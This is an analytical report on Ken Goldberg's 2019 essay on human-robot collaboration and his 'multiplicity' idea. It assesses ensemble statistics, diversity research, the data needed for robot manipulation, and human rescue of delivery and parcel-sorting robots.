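# Ken Goldberg's essay "Robots and the return to collaborative intelligence" (2019)

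## What is the essay, and what was it responding to?

Ken Goldberg's *Robots and the return to collaborative intelligence* is a three-page comment on robots and the people who work with them, published in January 2019 in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (volume 1, issue 1, pages 2–4). The journal was new that year, one of three titles that Springer Nature announced in *New launches for 2019*. Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, lists the piece as a "Commentary" at the end of his undated text *Multiplicity*, so it is an opinion piece rather than a research paper. Its thesis, in brief, is that collaboration between people and robots will matter more than full autonomy, meaning a machine doing a whole task with no person directing, correcting or rescuing it. This account is based on Goldberg's other writings and on works that discuss the essay, not on its text.

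Goldberg's writings treat human help as a lasting part of a robot system's design. Even engineers who build people into their systems can treat full autonomy as the goal, which makes human help a stopgap. *Human–Machine Telecollaboration Accelerates the Safe Deployment of Large-Scale Autonomous Robots* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described more than 200 delivery robots in China that remote operators helped out of difficulty, but still called full autonomy the "end goal."

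### Goldberg's robots and the Telegarden

Goldberg has spent much of his career getting robots to handle objects. His doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon (1990) gave the first algorithm for turning polygonal parts to a known orientation, a routine need on assembly lines. His Berkeley laboratory later built the Dexterity Network, a system that practises grasping in simulation, where it can attempt millions of grasps in hours. ETCentric's *CES 2020* (2020), a report on a talk Goldberg gave a year after the essay, says that he had formed a company to sell the technology and that the laboratory was also working on surgical suturing.

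He has also promoted cloud robotics, in which robots keep much of their memory and computing on remote servers and pool what they learn. James Kuffner, a roboticist who moved from Carnegie Mellon to Google, coined the term in 2010. In an interview for The New York Times' *The Robot in the Cloud* (2014), Goldberg said that a skill that would take one robot 10,000 hours to learn would take a fleet of 10,000 robots only one hour. In a talk for the Aspen Institute, *Robots with the Heads in the Clouds*, he proposed that a robot should monitor its own confidence, stop when that confidence is too low, and send its data and video to a call centre, where a person would suggest a solution.

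Goldberg's best-known robot had almost no autonomy. In 1995, he and the artist Joseph Santarromana built the Telegarden with a small team. They put an industrial arm in the middle of a planter about three metres across, gave it a camera, a watering system and a nozzle for picking up seeds, and connected it to the web. Visitors moved the arm from their browsers and used a chat room to ask one another to water their plants while they were on holiday.

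The number of people who tended the garden was probably nearer ten thousand than the 100,000 usually cited for its popularity. Goldberg told The New York Times that more than 100,000 people "visited". *The TeleGarden* (Goldberg, 1996) reported that, as of April 1996, over 100,000 separate computers had opened the home page, but the garden had only some 7,500 registered members, and only members could plant and water. Membership eventually passed ten thousand, according to *Throwback*, from Ars Electronica, the Austrian institution that showed the work in Linz from 1996 to 2004. That was still a great many people for one robot arm, and Goldberg said in the Aspen Institute talk that, to his knowledge, no robot had ever had more operators.

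Goldberg took the idea further in a later project, which he described in *From Telegarden to Tele-Actor*. In it, an online audience jointly directs a person who moves around a distant place on its behalf. Long before 2019, he was building systems designed for many people to operate together.

### The alarm of 2014–2018

Public debate about AI in those years often invoked the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and transforms civilisation. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its standard form in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once something smarter than people drives progress, it can build something even smarter in less time, and the old models for predicting human affairs stop working. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

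By the middle of the 2010s, eminent people were issuing warnings of this kind in newspapers. In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last. Elon Musk spoke of an existential threat. People also had a more ordinary fear of losing their jobs. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* describes a 2013 University of Oxford report that put nearly half of all jobs at risk, and a *New Yorker* cover showing robots on a city street dropping coins into a human beggar's cup. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol. The reporter John Markoff wrote in *When Is the Singularity?* (2016) that some in Silicon Valley hailed the match as the forerunner of genuine thinking machines, while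 most researchers thought people would not be obsolete for a long time, if ever.

The debate mixes two worries, that machines will outthink people and that they will take people's jobs. The second could happen without the first. In *Rise of the robots*, in the *Financial Times* magazine, the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus distinguished between them, calling fears of an AI apocalypse "hugely inflated" but concern about displaced workers legitimate. Goldberg tends to combine them. In *Multiplicity* he defines the singularity as the moment when AI and robots surpass humans "and steal our jobs", whereas Vinge saw mass unemployment only as a symptom of its approach.

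Goldberg's fullest reply from this period is *Countering singularity sensationalism* (2015), a two-page review of three books in *Nature*. It opens with the "yellow peril", the racist nineteenth-century American panic that Chinese immigrants working in mines and on railways would take more and more jobs from citizens. Goldberg saw a similar collective fear in talk of a singularity. The comparison is an effective reminder that a whole society can frighten itself about newcomers who will work for less, but it is weak as an argument, because the history of prejudice against people cannot settle whether a given machine can do a given job.

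His more substantial arguments are about the books. Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* forecast that AI and robots would soon eliminate most jobs. Goldberg found the evidence "extremely sketchy", since it consisted mostly of popular magazine articles and, in one case, a conversation with a start-up's marketing director. He objected that Ford assumed progress in AI would follow the exponential growth of computing power, whereas historians of technology expect growth curves to flatten. He also objected that Ford assumed a fixed amount of work, so that whatever machines do is lost to people, and ignored the new jobs that technology creates. The first objection concerns when machines might eliminate most jobs and leaves open whether they eventually will. The second relies on the effects of earlier technologies, so it applies only if the new machines also leave plenty of work that people do better.

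The other two books made the positive case. Markoff's *Machines of Loving Grace* contrasted AI with intelligence amplification (IA), which uses computers to extend human thinking instead of replacing it. *Our Robots, Ourselves*, by the teleroboticist David Mindell, drew on decades of experience with machines in the deep sea, in aircraft and in space. Goldberg retells its story of a 1977 dive by the oceanographer Robert Ballard. Ballard was looking through the submersible's window at a newly found vent field when he noticed that his colleague Holger Jannasch had turned his back on it to watch the television image from the craft's camera, which gave a better view. Ballard realised that they could both have stayed at the surface. The story is an argument for taking people out of the machine while keeping them in charge of it.

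Mindell called the opposing ideal the "myth of full autonomy". He argued that a machine may run by itself for a while, but no machine works entirely independently, because its makers have built their intentions, assumptions and parameters into it. That is true, but a robot can carry its designers' assumptions and still finish a task with nobody directing, correcting or rescuing it. Whether robots can be fully autonomous in that sense is an engineering question that Mindell's observation doesn't settle.

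Goldberg ended the review by suggesting that "multiplicity", his name for diverse groups of people and machines solving problems together, is a more realistic idea than the singularity. He had already spoken on the theme at the World Economic Forum that January, and he returned to it in a *Wall Street Journal* article in 2017. The journalist Matt Simon wrote about the idea for *Wired* in January 2018. Goldberg had been discussing it publicly for four years when the 2019 essay appeared.

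He has also traced the fear back to old stories. In a later podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he named Pygmalion, the golem and Frankenstein as versions of one archetype, the artificial creature that almost always runs amok and makes its creator suffer. The golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure brought to life, and the creature in Mary Shelley's novel fit this description well enough. Pygmalion fits it badly, because in Ovid's telling the sculptor's statue comes to life and marries him. That story better suits Goldberg's other point, that people want robots as well as fear them. In the 2020 talk that ETCentric reported, he added that the Czech playwright Karel Čapek coined the word "robot" in 1920. Čapek's play is about manufactured workers who rise against the people who made them, so the word has been associated with that fear from the start. Goldberg then reminded the audience that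 people had once expected cash machines, spreadsheets and barcodes to replace human workers.

### What a "return" could refer to

The word "return" in the title implies that people and machines once collaborated, or that engineers once meant them to, and that the field then turned elsewhere. A documented tradition fits this description, and the account below describes that tradition rather than the essay's references. Goldberg certainly knew part of it, since the 2015 review credits the engineer Douglas Engelbart with the line of work that produced the mouse and the graphical interface.

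In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described how he tracked what he did during the hours he counted as work in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, though he admitted that one subject was a poor sample. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, for example, he spent several hours calculating to put the data into a common form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. From these findings, he proposed that people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would do the searching, calculating and plotting, fast enough for the two to work through a problem as colleagues do. People would also handle very improbable events, because the combined risk of all the possible ones was too large to neglect.

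Licklider wrote that in some large control systems of his day, the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic", meaning that they were intended to be fully automatic but fell short, and said they were not symbiotic. Of Goldberg's proposals, a stuck robot that phones a call centre looks much like a semi-automatic system in this sense, while a surgeon who guides a robotic instrument throughout an operation comes closer to a partnership.

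Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone, but expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Goldberg, by contrast, called the idea of superintelligence coming to dominate humans "science fiction" in an interview with Rotman Management (2020). One can return to Licklider's programme without sharing Goldberg's view, as long as the interim is not over.

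Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, was more interested in the person than in the pairing of person and computer. By augmentation he meant raising someone's ability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, tools, language and methods of working. He gave the example of an architect at a screen three feet across, with a computer as "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, sets wall heights and moves the building five feet. The computer redraws the view each time and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every decision about the building. Engelbart proposed to begin with tools for computer programmers and to use each gain in effectiveness to reach the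 next.

Vinge listed IA as another route to the singularity, so it was not simply a peaceful alternative. He thought it would probably be much easier than building an artificial mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings. He had hoped it would also be clearly safer, but concluded that he could not be sure.

Licklider and Engelbart were writing about thought, at desks. Collaboration with a robot, in a shared physical space, came in the 1990s with the "cobot", which Michael Peshkin and Edward Colgate developed at Northwestern University with General Motors. Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, described a device that could not move by itself. The simplest version is a handle mounted over a single wheel that rolls freely on a flat surface. A motor steers the wheel, and nothing drives it. Since a wheel rolls only in the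 direction it points, the steering angle $\alpha$ fixes the ratio between the handle's velocities along the two axes of the surface:

$$\frac{v_y}{v_x} = \tan\alpha$$

In open space, a sensor measures the user's push on the handle, and the computer keeps turning the wheel to face that way, so the handle moves wherever the user pushes it, like a caster on a piece of furniture. When the handle reaches a boundary defined in software, the computer turns the wheel parallel to the boundary. Pushing harder then only slides the handle along it, which feels to the user like a smooth, hard wall. As soon as the user pulls away, the handle moves freely again. A conventional robot arm would have to hold the same line by pushing back against the user with its motors, and motors strong enough to do that could hurt someone.

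Safety was one reason for the design, and the other was that robots could not do the job. A newsletter article for the engineering society SPIE (1997) explained that final assembly of a car, unlike body work and painting, depends on touch and vision, and that no robot yet performed such tasks reliably enough for the factory floor. Operators were therefore still needed. Colgate presented this as an advantage in IndustryWeek's *Here Come the Cobots*, saying the aim was to exploit the strengths of both the automation and the operator, "rather than fully automating". Better sensing and better hands would remove the second reason, but safety would matter for as long as anyone stood next to the machine. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Twenty Years Later Cobots Co-opt Assembly Lines* (2016), later cobots supplied a limited amount of force of their own, and "cobot" has since become a generic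 word for any collaborative robot.

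## What is multiplicity, and does the argument for it work?

Goldberg's multiplicity involves groups of people and machines, whereas a cobot pairs one worker with one machine. He argues for it mainly from diversity, claiming that a varied group should do better than any single member, whether its members are people or algorithms. The statistics behind this are sound when the members make different errors, but they prove less than Goldberg has said. In most of his examples, people also play a smaller part than "working together" suggests.

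### From Davos to "complementarity"

Goldberg presented the idea in January 2015 in a Davos debate on whether machines will make better decisions than humans. He rejected the choice, writing in the World Economic Forum essay *Will machines make better decisions than humans?* that the best decisions would come from diverse groups of humans working with diverse groups of machines. In an interview for Robohub's *Forget Singularity, let's talk Multiplicity* (2015), he said the idea built on research into groups of people (collective intelligence) and groups of algorithms (ensemble learning).

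In passages from his June 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in Boing Boing's *Robots and humans, working together in harmony?*, Goldberg argued that multiplicity already underlay everyday software for web search, spam filtering, translation and navigation. Simon's *Wired* article followed in January 2018, and that September Goldberg co-wrote a study with the chief executive of a telecoms company. Tata Communications' *AI will diversify human thinking, not replace it* (2018) reports that 93 per cent of the 120 business leaders surveyed believed AI would enhance decision-making, and 75 per cent expected it to create new roles for their employees. Goldberg took the survey as a sign that multiplicity was "gaining traction", but it measured executives' expectations, so it is not evidence of whether mixed groups perform better.

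In his 2020 interview with the Rotman School of Management's magazine, Goldberg instead used the word "complementarity", which he defined as AI's potential to complement human abilities by reducing drudgery, leaving people more time for what they do best. This is a different argument from the one about diversity. An ensemble needs several members to attempt the same problem and make different mistakes, whereas a machine that takes over drudgery does a different job from the person. Goldberg conflated the two arguments when he called diversity a fundamental property of complementarity.

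In *Multiplicity*, Goldberg lists the 2019 essay first among the related pieces, so he evidently saw it as part of the same line of thought. But the essay may not use the word "multiplicity" or repeat the arguments examined here.

### What people contribute in Goldberg's examples

Goldberg's main example is Google's search engine. Its algorithms rank documents, and users supply feedback each time they click on a result or skip it. Goldberg points out in *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity* that people also contribute before anyone searches, because the engine can use the decisions they make about content and links when they write web pages. Spam filters improve similarly when users mark a message as spam or override the filter.

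Recommendation systems such as those of Amazon and Netflix use clustering. They group people whose past choices are similar, group items in the same way, and suggest to each person what others in the group have liked. New clicks keep the groups up to date as tastes change and new items arrive. The system therefore depends on a varied population, although each suggestion depends on certain people being alike.

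The equivalent for robots is cloud robotics. Besides remote computing and pooled learning, Goldberg includes shared libraries of images, maps and object data, and crowdsourcing, in which people label images or help a robot recover from an error. Only crowdsourcing needs people while the system is running. In the other parts, machines mostly share with each other, though people may have produced some of the data.

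Most of the people in these examples are probably not collaborators. Someone who clicks on a search result wants a document. They may not know that the click trains anything, and they have no say in what the engine is for. A pollster also depends on respondents, but nobody calls them co-authors of the poll. Marking an email as spam is a little closer to collaboration, since the user means to correct the filter. Wikipedia, which Goldberg mentioned to Robohub, is a clear case of collaboration among people, because its editors knowingly work on a shared product and can argue about what it should contain.

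Goldberg argues that these systems would quickly become outdated if people stopped providing input. That may well be true, but a machine can depend on human data, as it depends on its designers' assumptions, and still operate fully autonomously. If supplying data counts as collaboration, a robot that learned a whole task from human demonstrations and now does it alone is also an example of multiplicity, and multiplicity no longer contrasts with full autonomy.

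### What averaging can and cannot do

The mathematical part of the case comes from ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of several models. Suppose that $n$ models estimate the same quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many problems, each model's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of the errors contains $n$ terms of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

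$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{n}$$

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. With $s^2 = 1$, ten near-copies ($r = 0.9$) have a variance of 0.91, hardly better than one model, while ten nearly independent models ($r = 0.1$) have a variance of 0.19, a reduction of about four-fifths. This is the core of Goldberg's argument, and it is sound.

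It also shows that consulting several machines helps little when they make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to older language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models lowers the variance only from 1 to about 0.85. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, at which averaging three people would lower the variance to between 0.40 and 0.53. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and averaging cannot remove an error they all share.

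Better models may not be more diverse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies.

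Goldberg has repeatedly described the benefit of diversity as proved. In 2015 he wrote that a sufficiently diverse group of machines would learn to make better decisions than any single machine. The 2017 article and *Multiplicity* state that in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, a group of sufficiently diverse trees "will always outperform a single tree". In the 2020 interview he called this result "formal proof" of something also seen in human teams.

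The paper that introduced the method proves something more limited. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew each tree on a random resample of the data, let it consider only a few randomly chosen features at each branching, and had all the trees vote. The main theorem puts a ceiling on the error rate of a large forest. Let $\bar\rho$ be the average correlation between trees, and let $m$ be their strength, the average margin by which votes for the right answer exceed votes for the leading wrong one. Then:

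$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-m^2)}{m^2}$$

The ceiling on the forest's error depends on the strength of the trees as well as their diversity. It falls when the trees are stronger or less correlated. Breiman writes that it is "likely to be loose". In one of his experiments, an artificial problem with 1,000 inputs and ten possible answers, the strength was 0.28 and the correlation 0.065, which puts the ceiling at about 76 per cent. The forest's actual error was 2.8 per cent, and its average tree's error was 60 per cent. Since the ceiling is higher than the average tree's error, the theorem does not guarantee that this forest will be more accurate than its average tree.

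A second theorem, for forests that predict a number, comes closer to Goldberg's claim. If each tree is right on average, the forest's mean squared error is at most $\bar\rho$ times that of its average tree. This bound is the $rs^2$ that remains in the variance formula when $n$ is very large. But beating the average member is easier than beating the best one. Suppose two models have error variances of 1 and 9. The variance of their average is $(1 + 9 + 6r)/4$, which is 2.5 if their errors are uncorrelated and never falls below 1, the better model's own variance, even when $r = -1$. If the errors are uncorrelated, giving the better model nine-tenths of the weight lowers the variance to 0.9, but this requires knowing which model is better.

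Goldberg's claim is better supported in practice. In Breiman's main comparison, the forest beat its average tree on all 19 data sets, and in a vowel-recognition task the error fell from 30.4 to 3.4 per cent. Goldberg's "always" is a problem, and so is "sufficiently diverse", because without a threshold any failure can be blamed on too little diversity. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), Wood, Mu and colleagues argue that designers should balance diversity against the ensemble members' own errors instead of maximising it.

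### Does diversity matter more than intelligence?

Goldberg makes a parallel claim about people, that a group's diversity is more important than its "total IQ". In *Multiplicity has More Potential Than Singularity*, he cites *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) for this claim. In that study, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the researchers called this general ability the group's collective intelligence, or $c$. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and the cleverest member's intelligence (0.19).

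That supports only the part of Goldberg's claim about IQ. The study did not measure how differently the members thought. Groups with a high $c$ tended to have members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, more even speaking turns and a larger proportion of women. The proportion of women mattered largely because the women scored better on the eyes test. It doesn't measure diversity either, since it is highest in all-women groups, which have no mix of genders.

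Even the half about IQ is now disputed. According to *g versus c*, a review of 19 samples, every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the factor succeeded, but every independent attempt failed at least partly. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) found that two factors described their groups better than one, though they had only 29. They also cite studies by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

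The best-known formal argument for diversity is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They simulated a search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each "agent" was a rule of three jumps of different lengths. It moved whenever a jump led to a higher value and stopped when none did, and the next agent carried on from there. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.56, while teams of ten agents picked at random averaged 94.53. The best agents tended to use similar jumps, so they got stuck at the same points.

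The simulation favours diversity in two ways. First, the agents differed little in ability. In a run that Hong and Page report in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so agents chosen at random were nearly as able as the best. Second, each point's value was random and unrelated to its neighbours', so an expert had no pattern to learn. Hong and Page limited their conclusion to capable problem solvers and set aside the difficulties that diverse people may have in communicating.

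They also offered a theorem. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it was incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. The proof allows unlimited copies of each agent. Suppose there are six kinds. Fifty agents drawn at random will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions ensure that all six together find the best solution. But the best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best agent, and fifty copies do no better than one. Job applicants are not copies of one another, so the theorem has little bearing on hiring. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, and they did worse than the median random team. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, reached the more moderate conclusion that diversity may sometimes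 beat ability, but these models give no reliable evidence of when.

### From algorithms to mixed groups

Results about averaging can apply to people and machines if the mixed group works like an ensemble. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested such groups. Physicians and five language models separately diagnosed the same 2,133 written cases, and a formula combined their answers, giving more weight to the more accurate sources. The mixed groups did better than groups of physicians or of models alone. Each model missed the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and an individual physician named it in roughly a third of those. These were GPT-4-generation models, so the size of the benefit may have changed, but the result shows that the principle can hold across people and machines.

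Usually, though, no formula combines the answers. A person sees the machine's answer and then decides, often without knowing how far to trust it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when such a person can be sure of gaining. Let $\delta$ be the smallest covariance between the machine's answer and the truth that the person thinks possible, and $\gamma$ the largest covariance between the machine's errors and their own. A rule that uses the machine's answer is then guaranteed to improve the person's estimates only if

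$$\gamma < \delta \times (\text{share of noise in the person's own judgement})$$

If $\delta$ is 0.5 and a fifth of the variance in the person's judgement is noise, $\gamma$ has to stay below 0.1. The condition becomes stricter as the person's judgement improves. It is easy to meet when the person's errors and the model's do not overlap, or tend in opposite directions. But Byun and Wilder found that the errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social-science data. They argue that relying on the machine in that situation mostly reflects the person's weakness, and is a step towards automation.

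People can also combine the answers badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the machine's agreement as independent confirmation when both have drawn on the same evidence. That person counts the evidence twice and becomes too confident. A random forest doesn't have this problem, because each tree's vote is computed without using the other trees' votes.

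Goldberg has been more cautious about this step than about the others. In an undated interview with Deutsche Telekom, he said there was not yet a good science of why groups do better, and he asked whether results about random forests could be applied to human groups. That is a reasonable research question, and Zöller and colleagues have since given it a partly positive answer.

The argument applies less well to physical work. When a robot cannot pick up a cup and a person takes over the controls, there are not two estimates to average. The person helps because they can do something the robot cannot. Goldberg's case for keeping people involved with robots therefore depends less on the mathematics of ensembles than on which abilities robots still lack and how long they will lack them.

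## Why did Goldberg expect robots to go on needing people?

Goldberg thinks robots will go on needing people mainly because handling objects is very hard for machines and roboticists lack the data to train them to do it well. He accepts that this will change, so his claim is about how long robots will need people. The statements examined here come from an interview with 80,000 Hours, which seems to date from 2024, and from talks and articles from 2025 and 2026.

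### Why handling objects is hard

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that much of what people do easily is hard for robots, and vice versa. Goldberg's examples were lifting heavy objects, which is easy for robots, and clearing up after a dinner party, which is very hard for them. He said the paradox had held for 35 years. One common explanation is that seeing and grasping have been evolving for far longer than language, so seeing and grasping feel effortless however complex they are. Goldberg accepted this explanation only in part and added a geometric one.

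A rigid object can move in six independent ways, three for its position and three for its orientation. A hand with fingers brings the number to about 20. In a 2026 conference talk, which appears in Chinese in 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, Goldberg put the number for a humanoid's hands and arms at more than 50. The number of possible poses grows exponentially with the number of independent movements. A controller that distinguishes ten settings for each of 20 joints has $10^{20}$ poses to choose from at every moment, compared with about 20,000 options, by Goldberg's figure, for a writer choosing the next word.

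Robots may need far fewer examples than the number of poses suggests, though, if useful motions share structure. Goldberg saw a "glimmer of hope" in how neural networks handle images. The space of possible images is also unimaginably large, but he pointed out that the networks can compress an image into 100 or 200 bits and then reconstruct it, because real images have so much structure in common.

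Contact is a separate problem. A pencil pushed across a table with one finger soon swings away. Its path depends on microscopic contacts hidden underneath it, so Goldberg argues that no sensor or model will ever predict the motion exactly. People can't predict it either, but they can close their fingers around an object so that it can't slip away, a technique roboticists call caging. Robots therefore need grasps that tolerate error, and human hands show that such grasps are possible. Cables, cloth and human tissue are even harder to handle because they bend as well as move. Clear glass or a change in the light can also stop a robot's cameras from detecting objects correctly.

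All this matters more when a mistake would do more harm. A drone that drifts can correct itself. A parcel sorter can drop about 1 per cent of its parcels without anyone minding much. Parcels are also usually opaque, with a flat side for a suction cup. At the dinner table, an error of a millimetre can make a gripper break a wine glass. In surgery, a small slip can puncture an organ.

### A middle course in surgery

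For surgery, Goldberg proposes "augmented dexterity", which lies between remote control and autonomy. Today's surgical robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person controls them from a distance, much like puppets. With augmented dexterity, the surgeon would stay in charge but let the robot do part of the operation, such as suturing, where uniform stitches help a wound to heal.

The robot has to find a thin, shiny, curved needle and push it in at the right point. A second gripper then pulls it through and tightens the thread enough to close the wound without pinching off the blood supply. The thread, which is even harder to see than the needle, tends to tangle. Goldberg told 80,000 Hours that his laboratory's robot had passed a needle between its grippers 50 times in a row and had sewn six stitches with no human help. The robot was not ready for patients. He expected robots to help surgeons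 in this way within a decade, and surgeons to remain necessary for at least 30 or 40 years.

Whether this is autonomy depends on how broadly the task is defined. A robot that sews six stitches unaided is fully autonomous at stitching, but the operation as a whole is still collaborative. If surgeons handed over one sub-task after another, they could end up with little to do, so augmented dexterity could be a step toward autonomy.

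### The data gap

Language models became fluent by training on enormous amounts of text, and many roboticists hope robots can learn the same way. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the long version of a *Science Robotics* editorial, Goldberg (2025) explained why he expected this to be slow. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest reported dataset of this kind held about one year of it. Collecting data at that rate, he wrote, would produce a general-purpose robot in 100,000 years.

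He considered four ways to close the gap. In teleoperation, a person repeatedly guides a robot through a task while the system records data from its cameras and joints. This is slow, because eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, as he put it in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Simulation is much faster and works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, because tiny errors in modelling friction and contact are enough to make a real robot drop things. YouTube alone has some 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers from a flat picture.

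Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that are already doing useful work. The data improve the robot, which can then take on related tasks and collect more data, a cycle he calls a "data flywheel". (Cloud robotics, in which robots share what they learn, rests on a similar idea.) But a robot has to work well enough to sell before it has collected the data that would improve it.

His answer is good old-fashioned engineering (GOFE), his name for modular robot design based on explicit models from geometry and physics. One module might estimate a parcel's position from noisy camera readings, another calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper there, and a third plan a path around the sides of the bin. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately. An "end-to-end" model instead learns a single mapping from camera images to motor commands. In the interview *Combining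 cultures, from code to canvas* (Scallan, September 2026), Goldberg added that a geometric method that works in one place also works in another after a change of coordinates, without new data.

Goldberg argued in the 2026 talk that robots need more than data. He said Tesla had about nine billion miles of driving data, roughly 50 times as much as Waymo, Google's robot taxi company, yet Waymo often did better on measures such as how frequently a person has to take over. He conceded that Waymo's laser sensors might explain some of this. The comparison can't isolate the effect of engineering because the companies differ in many other ways, but it suggests that more data alone won't guarantee a better robot.

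### Would it really take 100,000 years?

The 100,000-year wait assumes that people go on collecting robot data at a constant rate. If the stock doubled every year instead, the time needed to grow from $S$ years of data to 100,000 would be

$$t = \log_2\left(\frac{100{,}000}{S}\right)$$

Starting from one year of data, the wait is about 17 years. By September 2026, Goldberg told Scallan that robotics had 10 to 100 years of data, which would shorten the wait to between 10 and 13 years. In his conference talk earlier that year, he had said "a few years". The estimates vary partly because it is unclear what to count. The 2025 text mentions that Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company, had gathered 22 years of data, compared with one year in the largest teleoperated dataset.

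Yearly doubling is also a demanding assumption. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics company Generalist, reported 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of data on handling objects, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 Generalist had half a million hours, or about 57 years. Ten thousand hours a week adds roughly 59 years of data each year, and at that constant rate the company would take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data. To get there in a decade or so, it would have to keep doubling the rate as well. Goldberg was as sceptical of exponential growth in the 80,000 Hours interview as in his review of Ford's book.

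Generalist's data also come from a source missing from Goldberg's list. People wore cheap recording devices during ordinary activities, so collecting the data required no robot, and the company trained its base model on no robot data. The company's hours of data are therefore not quite the robot data that Goldberg was counting.

Years of text and years of motion are probably not comparable. At 250 words a minute, a person reads 15,000 words in an hour. A robot joint that receives 50 commands a second gets 180,000 in an hour, but most of them barely differ from the one before. A count of hours also doesn't show how repetitive the data is. Goldberg is a co-author of Open X-Embodiment, a pooled dataset covering 160,000 tasks, and he said in the 2026 talk that most of the tasks come down to picking up one object and putting it on another.

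Robot models also don't have to learn everything from robot data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe the robotics company Physical Intelligence's model of the same name. They built it on a model that had already learned from images and text, so it did not have to learn from robot data what a fridge is. They also found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Goldberg, however, expects movement to need more data than language did.

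So the 100,000 years convey a difference in scale, but nobody knows whether robots need that much data or whether it would be enough. There may be no such threshold. Generalist fitted its results on new tasks with a power law, in which the error in predicting the next action depends on the amount of training data $D$:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for each task. Halving the error always takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, so performance improves steadily but never closes the gap.

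### The people behind Waymo and Ambi

Goldberg's two examples of the flywheel, Waymo and Ambi, show how people and robots collaborate in practice. When a Waymo taxi meets unfamiliar circumstances, a person logs in remotely to guide it. Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and human operators help out. Goldberg still calls Ambi's robots "fully autonomous", a looser use of the term than in this report, which doesn't apply it to machines that need human help. He co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in the approach he recommends.

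Suppose a robot needs three one-minute rescues an hour. One person could in principle look after 20 such robots, though the real number would be lower because two robots will sometimes get stuck at once. If better software cut the rescues to one an hour, the limit would rise to 60 robots, and the rescue work per parcel would fall by two-thirds. The system would still need people, but far fewer for the same number of parcels. Goldberg's flywheel tends to reduce rescues in this way, since each failure supplies data on a case the robot couldn't handle.

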